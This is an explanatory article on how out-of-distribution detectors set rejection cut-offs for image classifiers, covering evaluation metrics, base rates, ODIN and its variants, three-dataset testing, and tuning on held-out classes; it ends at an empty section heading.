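# How out-of-distribution detectors set their cut-offs for high-dimensional inputs

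## Scores, cut-offs and the meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that identifies inputs that differ from the data a model learned from. Developers train a model on a fixed set of examples and assume that later inputs will come from the same statistical distribution, but often they don't. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier alone labels each selfie as some kind of food, but adding a detector lets the system set the selfie aside for a person to look at. In a self-driving car, a similar mechanism could hand control back to the driver. The name "OOD detection" dates from 2017, but related fields such as outlier detection and anomaly detection are older.

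A detector computes a score, a single number for how unusual an input looks, and rejects the input if the score is above a cut-off, which papers usually call the threshold. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores but have done much less work on cut-offs, so anyone deploying a detector has usually had to choose a cut-off for each new task.

### From a picture to a decision

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as birds, dogs and trucks, has no class for apples. Its last layer always spreads a total probability of one over its ten classes, so it might label a photograph of an apple "bird" with probability 0.55. A simple score subtracts the highest probability from one. The apple scores 0.45, while an ordinary dog photograph labelled "dog" with probability 0.98 scores 0.02. Yang and colleagues trace the whole line of research back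 to this baseline.

A cut-off of 0.3 rejects the apple and accepts the dog. A cut-off of 0.5 lets the apple through as a bird, although the network and the picture are exactly the same as before. In symbols, with s(x) for the score of input x and τ for the cut-off:

reject x if s(x) > τ

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering 40 detection methods, presents a detector in essentially this form and describes τ only as "a case-dependent threshold".

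A cut-off is harder to set for images and text than for, say, a temperature sensor. An engineer can plot a year of temperatures and see where the normal readings stop. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), which is too many to plot in the same way. The detector reduces them to a single score, and the cut-off has to treat all pictures with the same score alike, even if they are as different as an apple, a badly blurred dog and a dog half hidden behind a fence.

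### Error rates, and a name with two meanings

Two rates describe how a detector behaves at a given cut-off. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it rejects, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it rejects:

false-alarm rate = Pr(s(X) > τ, given that X is in-distribution)

detection rate = Pr(s(X) > τ, given that X is OOD)

Raising τ can only lower both, or leave them where they are. Every cut-off is therefore a trade between missed outliers and needless rejections.

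To compare scores without making that trade, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as τ varies over all its possible values. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) explains that the AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input scores higher than a randomly drawn in-distribution input, with ties counted as half. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every OOD input above every in-distribution input has an AUROC of 1.

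The other common metric is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when τ is set so that it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower value is better. The name stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" and treats in-distribution inputs as positives, so an accepted OOD input is a false positive. If OOD inputs are treated as positives instead, FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

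Many researchers instead treat OOD inputs as the positive class. They compute FPR95 by setting τ so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, then measuring the share of in-distribution inputs it rejects. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) defines it this way, as does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, as does *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a task-oriented survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, mixes the two conventions. It names OOD as the positive class but measures FPR95 at the threshold where 95% of in-distribution data pass.

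The difference can be large. Suppose in-distribution scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Accepting 95% of in-distribution inputs puts τ at about 1.64, and 25% of OOD inputs are then accepted too. Catching 95% of OOD inputs puts τ at about −0.29, and 61% of in-distribution inputs are then flagged. The same detector on the same data therefore has an FPR95 of either 25% or 61%, depending on the definition. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found both versions in the literature, along with papers that never state which class is positive. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted.

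### Good figures without a usable cut-off

A research team can publish excellent values of both measures without choosing a τ that someone could deploy. AUROC by definition depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every (positive) score, or taking its logarithm, changes every possible cut-off but not the AUROC.

FPR95 uses a cut-off, but an evaluation script typically computes it from the test scores, records the miss rate and then discards the cut-off. The 95% is standard in the field and isn't based on how many false alarms a particular hospital or factory can tolerate. The other convention is even harder to apply in deployment, because finding the cut-off requires the outliers' scores, which a deployed system does not have in advance.

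Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object mainly to scoring each pair of data sets separately, which lets the cut-off shift from one kind of outlier to the next. They tested ODIN, a well-known detector, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single cut-off set to give a 5% false-alarm rate. It missed 4.3% of the images in Tiny ImageNet (small pictures of other objects), 11.4% of those in LSUN (scenes) and 50.9% of those in SVHN (house numbers). The corresponding AUROCs were 99.1%, 97.9% and 89.9%. The SVHN figure might look good on its own, even though the detector misses half the house numbers at this cut-off. A cut-off tailored to SVHN makes the false-alarm and miss rates equal at 18.5%, but choosing it requires knowing in advance that the outliers will be house numbers.

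They also constructed hypothetical detectors with identical AUROCs. In one, a wide gap separates the in-distribution scores from the OOD scores. In another, the two groups almost touch, so a small mistake in placing τ ruins the result. They propose a measure that improves as the gap widens, calculated by averaging the two error rates over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. It indicates how much error in placing τ a detector can tolerate but, as they concede, it summarises all cut-offs, like AUROC, and does not identify one to use. They recommend reporting it with the error rates at a single cut-off, fixed beforehand and used for every OOD data set.

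*OOD-RL-Bench* gives a more recent example of the difference between how well detectors rank inputs and how well they decide which to flag. On simple anomalies, much the same few detectors do best on AUROC, false alarms and detection delay. On more complex anomalies, the best detectors differ by measure, and a detector that ranks anomalies well may take a long time to produce a score past its calibrated cut-off.

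### What counts as out-of-distribution

To compute any of these rates, researchers must first sort the test inputs into in-distribution and OOD. They do this in different ways, and Yang and colleagues describe three.

The broadest definition, by source, counts an input as OOD if it comes from any distribution other than the training distribution. Most work on classifiers uses a narrower definition, by class, under which an input is OOD if its true label is not among those the classifier learned. A third definition, by competence, covers any input to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want" let developers treat an input as OOD even if the model might handle it.

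Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they supplied one for distributions over pairs of an input and its label. A distribution counts as OOD if, for any fraction below one, some region holds more than that fraction of its probability while the in-distribution probability there is arbitrarily small. This means the two distributions put their probability in separate regions. In their example, a picture of a car with the label "car" has zero probability in a data set of animals.

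The apple is OOD on every definition, but whether a pencil sketch of a dog is OOD depends on the definition. The CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on dogs, but only in photographs. The sketch is therefore OOD if we define the term by source, and in-distribution if we define it by class. If we define it by competence, the answer depends on whether this particular classifier recognises the dog.

| Input | By source | By class | By competence |
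|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an apple | reject | reject | reject |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "dog" | reject | accept | accept |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "cat" | reject | accept | reject |
| Ordinary dog photograph, labelled "cat" | accept | accept | reject, on a strict reading |

Specialists call the change from photograph to sketch a covariate shift (the inputs look different but the set of labels stays the same) and the introduction of apples a semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted pictures as in-distribution because a blurry dog is still a dog. Their formal definition does not obviously agree with this. Sketches and photographs also occupy separate regions of the input space, so a data set of sketches would be OOD for a photograph classifier unless the reference distribution is widened to include them.

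Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023) openly stretch the meaning of "out-of-distribution" in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*. They judge inputs against an "intended distribution", the images a classifier should be able to handle, whether or not its training set included any like them. A classifier trained on birds in trees should also accept birds on snow, but it should reject a picture that has no bird in it or is too dark or blurred to label. The idea is sensible, and it gives the responsibility to a person who can state what the system is for, which is probably right. It still needs a cut-off, though. An image counts as intended if its probability under the intended distribution exceeds some small number ε, and the definition doesn't specify ε.

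The choice of definition changes the results considerably. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and resampled pictures of known objects to the in-distribution side of an ImageNet test, most detectors' AUROC on the harder outliers fell by more than 10%, because the detectors were reacting to style as well as content. Under the class definition, flagging an altered picture of a known object is a false alarm. But the accuracy of the benchmark's standard classifier also fell, from 76% on the ordinary test images to 54% on the combined set, so many of these supposed false alarms would have prevented a wrong answer.

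Researchers still disagree about whether covariate-shifted images count as out-of-distribution. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers into one detector, treats them as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to label them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a covariate shift can leave the classification task without a sensible answer even though the labels have not changed, and that the right response is then to discard the prediction. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes an intermediate proposal by Averly and Chao to split shifted images according to whether the model predicts them correctly, and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) similarly distinguishes detecting new classes from detecting failures. The difference matters in practice, because in most of the experiments in *Out-Of-Distribution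 Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), even a perfect detector of OOD inputs would have missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors.

No experiment can settle this, because users want different inputs rejected. An app that names the animal in a child's drawing has to accept sketches, while a hospital may well want to reject any scan that differs from the training data. Yang and colleagues accept that policy for high-risk medical systems. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists image quality, viewing angle and acquisition protocol among the changes worth detecting, though none of them alters the diagnosis a scan should receive. The app's developer and the hospital could use the same network and the same score and still need different cut-offs, because they disagree about which rejections are mistakes.

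### When outliers are rare

Even with the definition settled, a cut-off that looks strict can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detects 90 of the OOD inputs but also rejects 4,995 of the other 99,900. Fewer than one in fifty of the 5,085 rejected inputs are actually OOD.

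The general formula gives the precision, the share of alarms that are correct. With π for the proportion of OOD inputs, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is 0.001 and the precision is 1.8%. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate must be.

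The problem tends not to show up in benchmarks, because they contain many outliers. The tests in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used one OOD example for every five in-distribution ones. At that ratio, the detector above would have a precision of 78%. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both settings, since neither depends on π.

Small errors in the false-alarm rate matter for the same reason. If the rate drifts from 5% to 6%, the system above produces another 999 false alarms. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) warned of this problem and identified one cause. Different classes have different false-alarm rates under a single cut-off, so a change in the mix of classes changes the overall rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, calculated the precision of two systems, assuming that 1%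 of images are synthetic. The precision of a single detector was 57%. For an ensemble with a false-positive rate 9.4 times as high, it was 13%, so nearly nine in ten of the ensemble's alerts would be false. The study advises practitioners to derive their thresholds from their own base rate.

### Reading a cut-off from data or computing it from a model

Suppose the owner of the CIFAR-10 classifier accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. There are broadly two ways to turn that rate into a value of τ.

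A data-driven cut-off is set directly from observed scores. For example, the detector's owner keeps 1,000 in-distribution photographs out of training (a calibration set), scores them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as the cut-off, leaving 50 scores above it. *Class-wise Thresholding* describes this as the commonly used method. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution. Tuning τ on sample outliers, a data set chosen to represent the OOD inputs, is also data-driven.

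A model-driven cut-off comes from a calculation. The owner might fit a bell curve to the same 1,000 scores and set τ at the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, the point that 5% of a bell curve exceeds. Other model-driven rules start from the errors that the deployed classifier is expected to make. Model-driven rules can work with less data, but their accuracy depends on their assumptions. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a long tail of high ones, the bell-curve method gives a false-alarm rate of about 7% instead of the intended 5%.

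Each recipe has very little to tune, but the owner still has to choose the 5% rate, perhaps from the number of alarms that staff can check in a day, or from how much harm a missed outlier does compared with a false alarm. That choice can make the cut-off unreliable. A team that can live with about 100 false alarms in 100,000 inputs needs a rate near 0.1%. If the team reads the cut-off from 1,000 calibration scores, it depends on the one or two highest of them. If the team computes the cut-off from the bell curve when the scores are really exponential, it gets roughly 1,670 false alarms instead of 100.

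## Cut-offs tuned on sample outliers, and on held-out classes

A target false-alarm rate determines the cut-off once a detector has a score, but it doesn't determine the adjustable settings that most scores have. From 2017 onwards, researchers commonly chose these settings by testing the detector on sample outliers. The best settings often differed from one set of outliers to another, and every change of settings shifts all the scores. A new pairing of training data and outliers could therefore need its own settings and cut-off.

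### ODIN's three settings

One example is ODIN, the detector that missed half the house numbers in the test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) designed it to run on a trained classifier without retraining. Its three settings are a temperature T, a perturbation size ε and a cut-off δ.

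The temperature changes how the classifier's outputs become probabilities. A classifier with N classes produces N raw outputs, called logits, written f₁(x) to f_N(x). The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one, and ODIN first divides each logit by T. Its confidence in an input is the highest resulting probability:

S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary highest probability from the apple example. Suppose a dog photograph gets a logit of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for each of the other eight classes, and an outlier gets 10 for one class and 6.8 for each of the other nine. At T = 1 both have a confidence of 0.73, so no cut-off can separate them. At T = 1000 the dog photograph's confidence is 0.1008 and the outlier's is 0.1003.

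The two confidences are now very close, but the dog's is higher than the outlier's, as it should be. When the temperature T is large, confidence depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is 9 for the dog and 3.2 for the outlier. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. A network's output for the dog class was close to its output for cat and far from its outputs for car and truck, while an outlier's outputs, apart from the largest, were bunched together. The benefit of raising the temperature levels off above about 100.

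ODIN next alters the image slightly. It computes which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the confidence, and moves every value by ε in that direction:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

For small ε, the logarithm of the confidence rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In-distribution images tend to have larger gradients than out-of-distribution images, so their confidence rises more and the gap between the two groups widens. If ε is too large, this approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

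The last step accepts the image if S(x̃; T) is greater than δ. (In the notation of the previous section, the score is 1 − S and the cut-off τ is 1 − δ.) In the example, δ has to lie between 0.1003 and 0.1008. A cut-off in that range would be useless for a classifier with 100 classes, whose confidences at this temperature all lie near 0.01. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that ODIN's confidences are always close to 1/N, and that people who use temperature to make a classifier's probabilities more accurate choose a much lower one.

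T and ε determine how the detector ranks images, so they affect the AUROC, while δ only sets where that ranking is cut. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using outliers. For each OOD data set, they set aside 1,000 images, tried 10 temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95 on those images. They then tested on the rest of the data set. They set δ to the score that 95% of in-distribution images exceed, which requires no outliers once T and ε are known.

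This procedure tuned the detector separately for each kind of outlier. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, the seven OOD data sets led to six different values of ε, from 0.0018 to 0.0038. The best temperature was 1000 for the five sets of photographs and 1 for the two sets of random noise. The tuned detectors did much better than the plain highest probability. On a CIFAR-10 network, for example, FPR95 for cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. But someone deploying the CIFAR-100 network would have had to know which outliers to expect before choosing ε.

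Liang and colleagues tuned the CIFAR-10 network on each of seven outlier sets in turn, tested it on all seven, and concluded that the choice of tuning outliers appears to be unimportant. Six of the tuning sets gave identical results, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all six had led to the same ε, 0.0014. The seventh, cropped LSUN scenes, led to an ε of zero. Tuning on it roughly doubled FPR95 for several other sets, for example from 7.5% to 14.9% on resized Tiny ImageNet and from 6.3% to 12.6% on iSUN, another set of scenes. These rates are all still far below the untuned baseline's 34% to 41%, so ODIN helps whichever set it is tuned on, but the choice matters to a user who has to promise a particular miss rate.

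Other researchers adopted the procedure. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) chose ODIN's temperature and perturbation size by minimising detection error on a validation set. *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization* (2021), a study of skin lesion photographs, used a stricter protocol, tuning ODIN on a single outlier set and reporting results on the others.

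### Removing the outliers from ODIN

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) aimed to choose T and ε without outliers. For ε, they still relied on the observation that a perturbation raises confidence most for in-distribution images. They tried six values and chose the one with the highest total confidence on in-distribution validation images. Each classifier therefore has a single ε, whatever outliers arrive later.

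They replaced the temperature with a quantity that the network learns. Each logit becomes a quotient:

fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

Here g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its features. The idea comes from the rule for conditional probability. A classifier outputs the probability of a class assuming that the input is in-distribution. For an outlier, the joint probability of "dog and in-distribution" might be 0.09 and the probability of "in-distribution" 0.1, which gives a misleading quotient of 0.9. If hᵢ behaves like the joint probability and g like the probability of being in-distribution, then the largest hᵢ is a better score than the quotient. Training doesn't force hᵢ and g to behave this way, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, so they tested several designs.

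Their comparison also included ODIN*, an intermediate version with T fixed at 1000 and ε chosen on in-distribution data. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, converted from the detection rates they report.

| Trained on | Outliers | ODIN, tuned on the same outliers | ODIN*, no outliers | Generalized ODIN, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (resized) | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (resized) | 3.8 | 40.8 | 2.4 |
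| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (resized) | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (resized) | 58.8 | 36.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN without outliers was hardly better than using the highest probability alone (FPR95 of 52.6% in the first row). Much of ODIN's published advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to have come from tuning on outliers. The CIFAR-100 results are less clear, since the untuned version beat the tuned one on two of three sets. Hsu and colleagues took the tuned figures from an earlier paper that used the same architecture, so differences between separately trained networks may explain some of this. The learned divisor did best in every row.

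Unlike ODIN, which runs on any finished network, Generalized ODIN needs a new one, and the redesigned CIFAR-100 classifier was about one percentage point less accurate. The gains also depended on what "out-of-distribution" means. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object and tested it on sketches of the same objects and on photographs of other objects. On the sketches, Generalized ODIN had an AUROC of 84.5%, against 75.5% for the plain highest probability. On the photographs of new objects, it had 69.8%, against 75.1%. If we define OOD inputs by class, the sketches are in-distribution, so Generalized ODIN was better at flagging inputs that it should have accepted.

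In Generalized ODIN, Hsu and colleagues leave the final cut-off open, to be chosen according to the application's requirements or the metric a researcher wants to compute.

### A class for everything else

Developers can use sample outliers more directly by training a ten-class classifier with an eleventh class, "none of the above", so that the network learns the boundary itself and needs no separate cut-off. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argue that this is not viable in practice. The developer must decide whether the extra class contains every possible array of pixels or only natural images, and a finite sample has to represent all that variety. The network must also become much more complex to learn it, which they regard as the most serious obstacle. They say the approach might work for low-dimensional inputs.

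Sample outliers can cover only a tiny share of the possible images, and that share shrinks rapidly as images get larger. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture is a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible pictures, or about 10 to the power 7,398. The training set contains 50,000. Adding a million outliers, or even a billion, would barely change the share left uncovered. There are about 10 to the power 1,888 possible greyscale pictures of the size used for handwritten digits, with 784 values each, and about 10 to the power 66,583 possible colour pictures of 96 by 96 pixels.

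The count alone doesn't prove that a "none" class must fail. The number of possible dog pictures is also astronomical, and a network learns to recognise dogs from 5,000 of them. Moreover, nearly all of the possible pictures look like static, which ODIN rejected almost perfectly in the original tests. The network can learn "dog" from a small sample because the dogs it sees later come from much the same source as the dogs in training. Outliers have no common source. A sample of house numbers tells the network about other house numbers, and perhaps about street signs, but there is no reason to expect it to help with X-rays. (Proofs about unseen outliers, which make this point precise, belong to the next section.)

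### Testing on a third data set

The same reasoning casts doubt on tests that use only two data sets. If researchers tune a detector on half of the house numbers and test it on the other half, they learn how well it detects house numbers. Shafaei and colleagues proposed a test with three data sets, which they called OD-test:

1. Train the underlying model on a source data set, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the cut-off and other settings that best separate source images from a first outlier set.
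3. Measure accuracy on fresh source images mixed with a second outlier set that played no part in tuning.

They tested each method on all 308 compatible triplets drawn from seven image collections and two kinds of random noise. For comparison, they ran the usual two-set test on all 46 possible pairs. Image sizes ranged from 784 values (handwritten digits, for example) to 27,648 (STL10, which has larger photographs), with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 3,072 and Tiny ImageNet at 12,288. Every test contained equal numbers of source images and outliers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

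Accuracy fell most for an ordinary network trained to tell source images from the first outlier set, a method close to the "none" class. Its accuracy was nearly perfect in the two-set test but averaged 68% on a third data set. In general, the two-set test most overstated the accuracy of the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers.

Accuracy was also much lower on high-dimensional images. A method that compares each image with its nearest training examples matched or beat the alternatives on the smallest images but had close to chance accuracy on the largest. Another, which flags images that a compression network cannot reconstruct, was nearly perfect on handwritten digits, but its accuracy fell quickly on more complex pictures. ODIN was consistently the best method on high-dimensional images, where the methods' average accuracies ranged from roughly 60% to 78%.

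Factors other than the number of dimensions also affected performance. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and number of images, but nearly every method did significantly worse on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. The nearest-neighbour method did better on STL10 than on Tiny ImageNet, although STL10 images have more than twice as many values. Shafaei and colleagues suggest this is because Tiny ImageNet is more varied.

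These results are from 2019, and detectors have since improved. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tested five recent detectors on ImageNet photographs with about 150,000 values each. The AUROCs were around 90% to 96% for outliers that differ clearly from the training images, and 71% to 78% for outliers that resemble them. But these AUROCs don't show that a cut-off set on one kind of outlier now works on another, because OD-test measured accuracy at a cut-off fixed on other outliers.

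A cut-off can fail in this way even when the score is excellent. Suppose in-distribution scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers used for tuning are easy, with mean 6 and the same spread. The best cut-off is then 3, which gives an accuracy of 99.9%. If later outliers are harder, with mean 3, the score still ranks them very well, with an AUROC of 98%, but a cut-off of 3 misses half of them and accuracy falls to 75%. Ignoring the sample outliers and using the 95% point of the in-distribution scores, about 1.64, would give an accuracy of 93% on the harder outliers, very close to the best possible.

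Tuning on easy outliers tends to produce a lax cut-off. Shafaei and colleagues recommend tuning on the widest available variety of anomalies and using a method less likely to overfit to them. More variety improves the cut-off only if the collection includes enough difficult outliers, since a few hard cases among thousands of easy ones barely change average accuracy.

### Cut-offs for threats that were absent from tuning

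Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, designed an experiment to study cut-offs. They noted that earlier papers had vaguely recommended a threshold that accepts a high proportion of in-distribution data. Their detectors had a slightly different task from the ones above. They had to reject images that the classifier mislabelled and accept all others, whatever the images' source. This is close to the definition of OOD by competence.

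One advantage of this definition is that a developer can tune the cut-off without any outliers, because classifiers make mistakes on ordinary images too. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the study was 93% accurate, so 5,000 test images would contain about 350 errors to tune on. Dang and colleagues compared four tuning sets:

- in-distribution images only
- in-distribution images and examples of the threat that the detector would later face
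- in-distribution images and examples of eight other threats
- in-distribution images and examples of all nine threats

The nine threats were three data sets with new classes, three changes in image quality (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks, which alter an image to cause an error. The test images were always the same mixture of in-distribution images and one threat. Combining three training sets, two network architectures and four scores gave 24 detectors, and there were 864 experiments in total.

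The first comparison, between tuning with and without examples of the threat, matters because detectors are mostly meant to catch problems that developers did not foresee. If developers already have examples of a problem their system will meet, they can usually add them to the training data, so a cut-off that works only for foreseen threats is of limited use.

The second comparison is about generic threats, which are easy to obtain from the internet or by distorting existing images. Dang and colleagues suggested that difficult examples might mark out the known classes more clearly, but that too diverse a collection might move the cut-off to a value that works for none of the examples in it.

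In early runs, adding outliers sometimes produced a cut-off that rejected every image. To find a cut-off, Dang and colleagues sorted the scores, calculated a measure of success at every position in the list and took the best position. They first used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected images that were errors) and recall (the share of errors that were rejected). The resulting cut-off rejected every test image in 116 of the 864 experiments (13%).

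The cause was the proportion of errors in the tuning sets. Suppose a tuning set contains 9,000 wrong predictions, most of them from added threats, and 1,000 correct ones. Rejecting everything gives a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, so F1 is 0.95. A sensible cut-off that catches 85% of the errors and rejects only 5% of the correct predictions has an F1 of 0.92, so the search selects the cut-off that rejects everything. Dang and colleagues tried duplicating examples from the smaller group until the two groups were roughly balanced. They also tried replacing F1 with the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct predictions accepted, which in this example is 0.90 for the sensible cut-off and zero for the one that rejects everything.

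The previous section showed that the proportion of outliers in deployment determines how many alarms are correct. The proportion in the tuning set affects the cut-off itself, and usually reflects how many outliers someone happened to collect. Adding generic threats changes this proportion, so a developer who doesn't rebalance the set may get a worse cut-off for reasons unrelated to what the threats look like.

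### Classes held out of training as stand-in outliers

Mondal and colleagues measured how much the score's settings depend on the choice of outliers. The OpenOOD benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues supplies a standard tuning set, with pictures from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR classifiers and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet classifiers. It also draws test outliers from both collections. When Mondal and colleagues tuned the same detectors on different outlier sets from the benchmark, FPR95 varied enough to change the detectors' ranking.

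Mondal and colleagues tuned VRA on different kinds of artificial outliers. VRA is a detector with three parameters that suppresses a network's weak internal activations, boosts the middling ones and caps the strong ones. Each time, they applied it to the same CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on the same Tiny ImageNet images. When they tuned it on images of random noise, its AUROC was 72.5%, the lowest of the five detectors. When they tuned it on CIFAR-10 images with small adversarial changes, its AUROC was 87.9%, the third highest.

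Their remedy uses the training set as its own source of outliers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the procedure starts by removing a few classes at random, say frogs and ships, and training a new network on the remaining eight. Frogs and ships are now outliers for this network, and the developer knows exactly which images they are. The developer repeats this with other random choices of classes, which gives N networks with N sets of stand-in outliers, and draws S tuning samples from each. A search then finds the detector settings φ that work best on average:

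average AUROC(φ, M) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/S) Σⱼ AUROC(φ; network i, sample j)

M is the number of classes held out. Averaging over many splits reduces the influence of any one choice of classes, such as frogs and ships. The developer runs the search for several values of M, draws fresh samples and keeps the M with the best average on them. The detector for the original ten-class network then uses the settings found for that M, and the network needs no retraining.

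If M is too small, the stand-in outliers cover little of the possible variety, and if it is too large, the new networks no longer resemble the original. Mondal and colleagues assume that held-out classes are hard to detect as outliers because they come from the same collection of photographs as the remaining classes. They conjecture that a detector tuned on these similar cases will also handle outliers that differ more from the remaining classes.

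They compared held-out classes with the two kinds of artificial outlier, random-noise images and adversarially altered images. For a fair comparison, they tuned the strength of the noise and of the alterations as carefully as they tuned M. The table shows how often the held-out classes gave the highest AUROC of the three methods, counted from the paper's values. If the methods were equally good, each would win about 4 of the 12 CIFAR tests and 5 of the 15 ImageNet tests.

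| Detector | Parameters to tune | Wins on CIFAR (of 12) | Wins on ImageNet (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (caps strong activations) | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| ASH (removes weak activations) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| KNN (distance to the nearest training examples) | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| VRA | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| PLF (reshapes activations with a three-piece linear function) | 7 | 10 | 12 |

The advantage is clearest for PLF, which has the most parameters. On a CIFAR-100 classifier with handwritten digits as outliers, its AUROC was 51.8%, hardly better than guessing, after tuning on random noise, and 78.7% after tuning on held-out classes. Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with several parameters overfit to artificial outliers, which agrees with Shafaei and colleagues' earlier finding about more flexible methods.

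Detectors with a single parameter have less to gain. KNN's six wins on CIFAR-10 were each by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the choice of tuning method made almost no difference. For ASH, artificial outliers were usually better, but the better kind depended on the network. Adversarial images won four of five tests on one ImageNet network, and random noise won all five on another. Generic outliers that are easy to produce can therefore work well, but a developer without real outliers to test on could not have known which kind to use.

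OpenOOD's own tuning outliers, which are real photographs selected for the purpose, are a harder comparison for the held-out classes. Mondal and colleagues describe the results as generally comparable, but for the two detectors with several parameters, the held-out classes gave a lower AUROC in 12 of 16 comparisons. They did worse in all eight comparisons on distant outliers, by as much as 3.4 percentage points, but better in four of the eight on close outliers. This is some evidence against the conjecture that a detector tuned on close outliers will do equally well on distant ones.

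In ODIN's original experiments, the best settings also depended on which outliers were used. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers. For those held-out classes, the best temperature was 1 on all three networks, with almost no perturbation, which makes ODIN nearly the same as scoring inputs by the network's highest class probability. For photographs from other collections, the best temperature was 1000. A developer who had tuned ODIN on held-out classes would have lost most of its benefit against more distant outliers.

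The rule for choosing M may also favor easier stand-in tasks, because it picks the M with the best average, and holding out more classes changes how hard the task is. In the tests on ImageNet-200 (a 200-class version of ImageNet), the rule selected 10 held-out classes for both ASH and PLF, although 10 gave the lowest average AUROC of the four values tried on the real outliers. The loss was less than one percentage point in both cases. Most detectors' results varied little with M, so this is a minor problem in practice.

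The main drawback is retraining. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried five values of M with ten random splits each, so they had to train 50 additional networks for each architecture. CIFAR-100 required 80 and the full ImageNet 30. They report roughly half an hour per experiment on a workstation and consider this manageable for classifiers of this kind. They warn that retraining could take a lot of computation for large language models and for tasks such as segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. It seems unlikely that anyone would train dozens of variants of a large language model to set seven numbers in a detector. Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

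### From tuned settings to a cut-off

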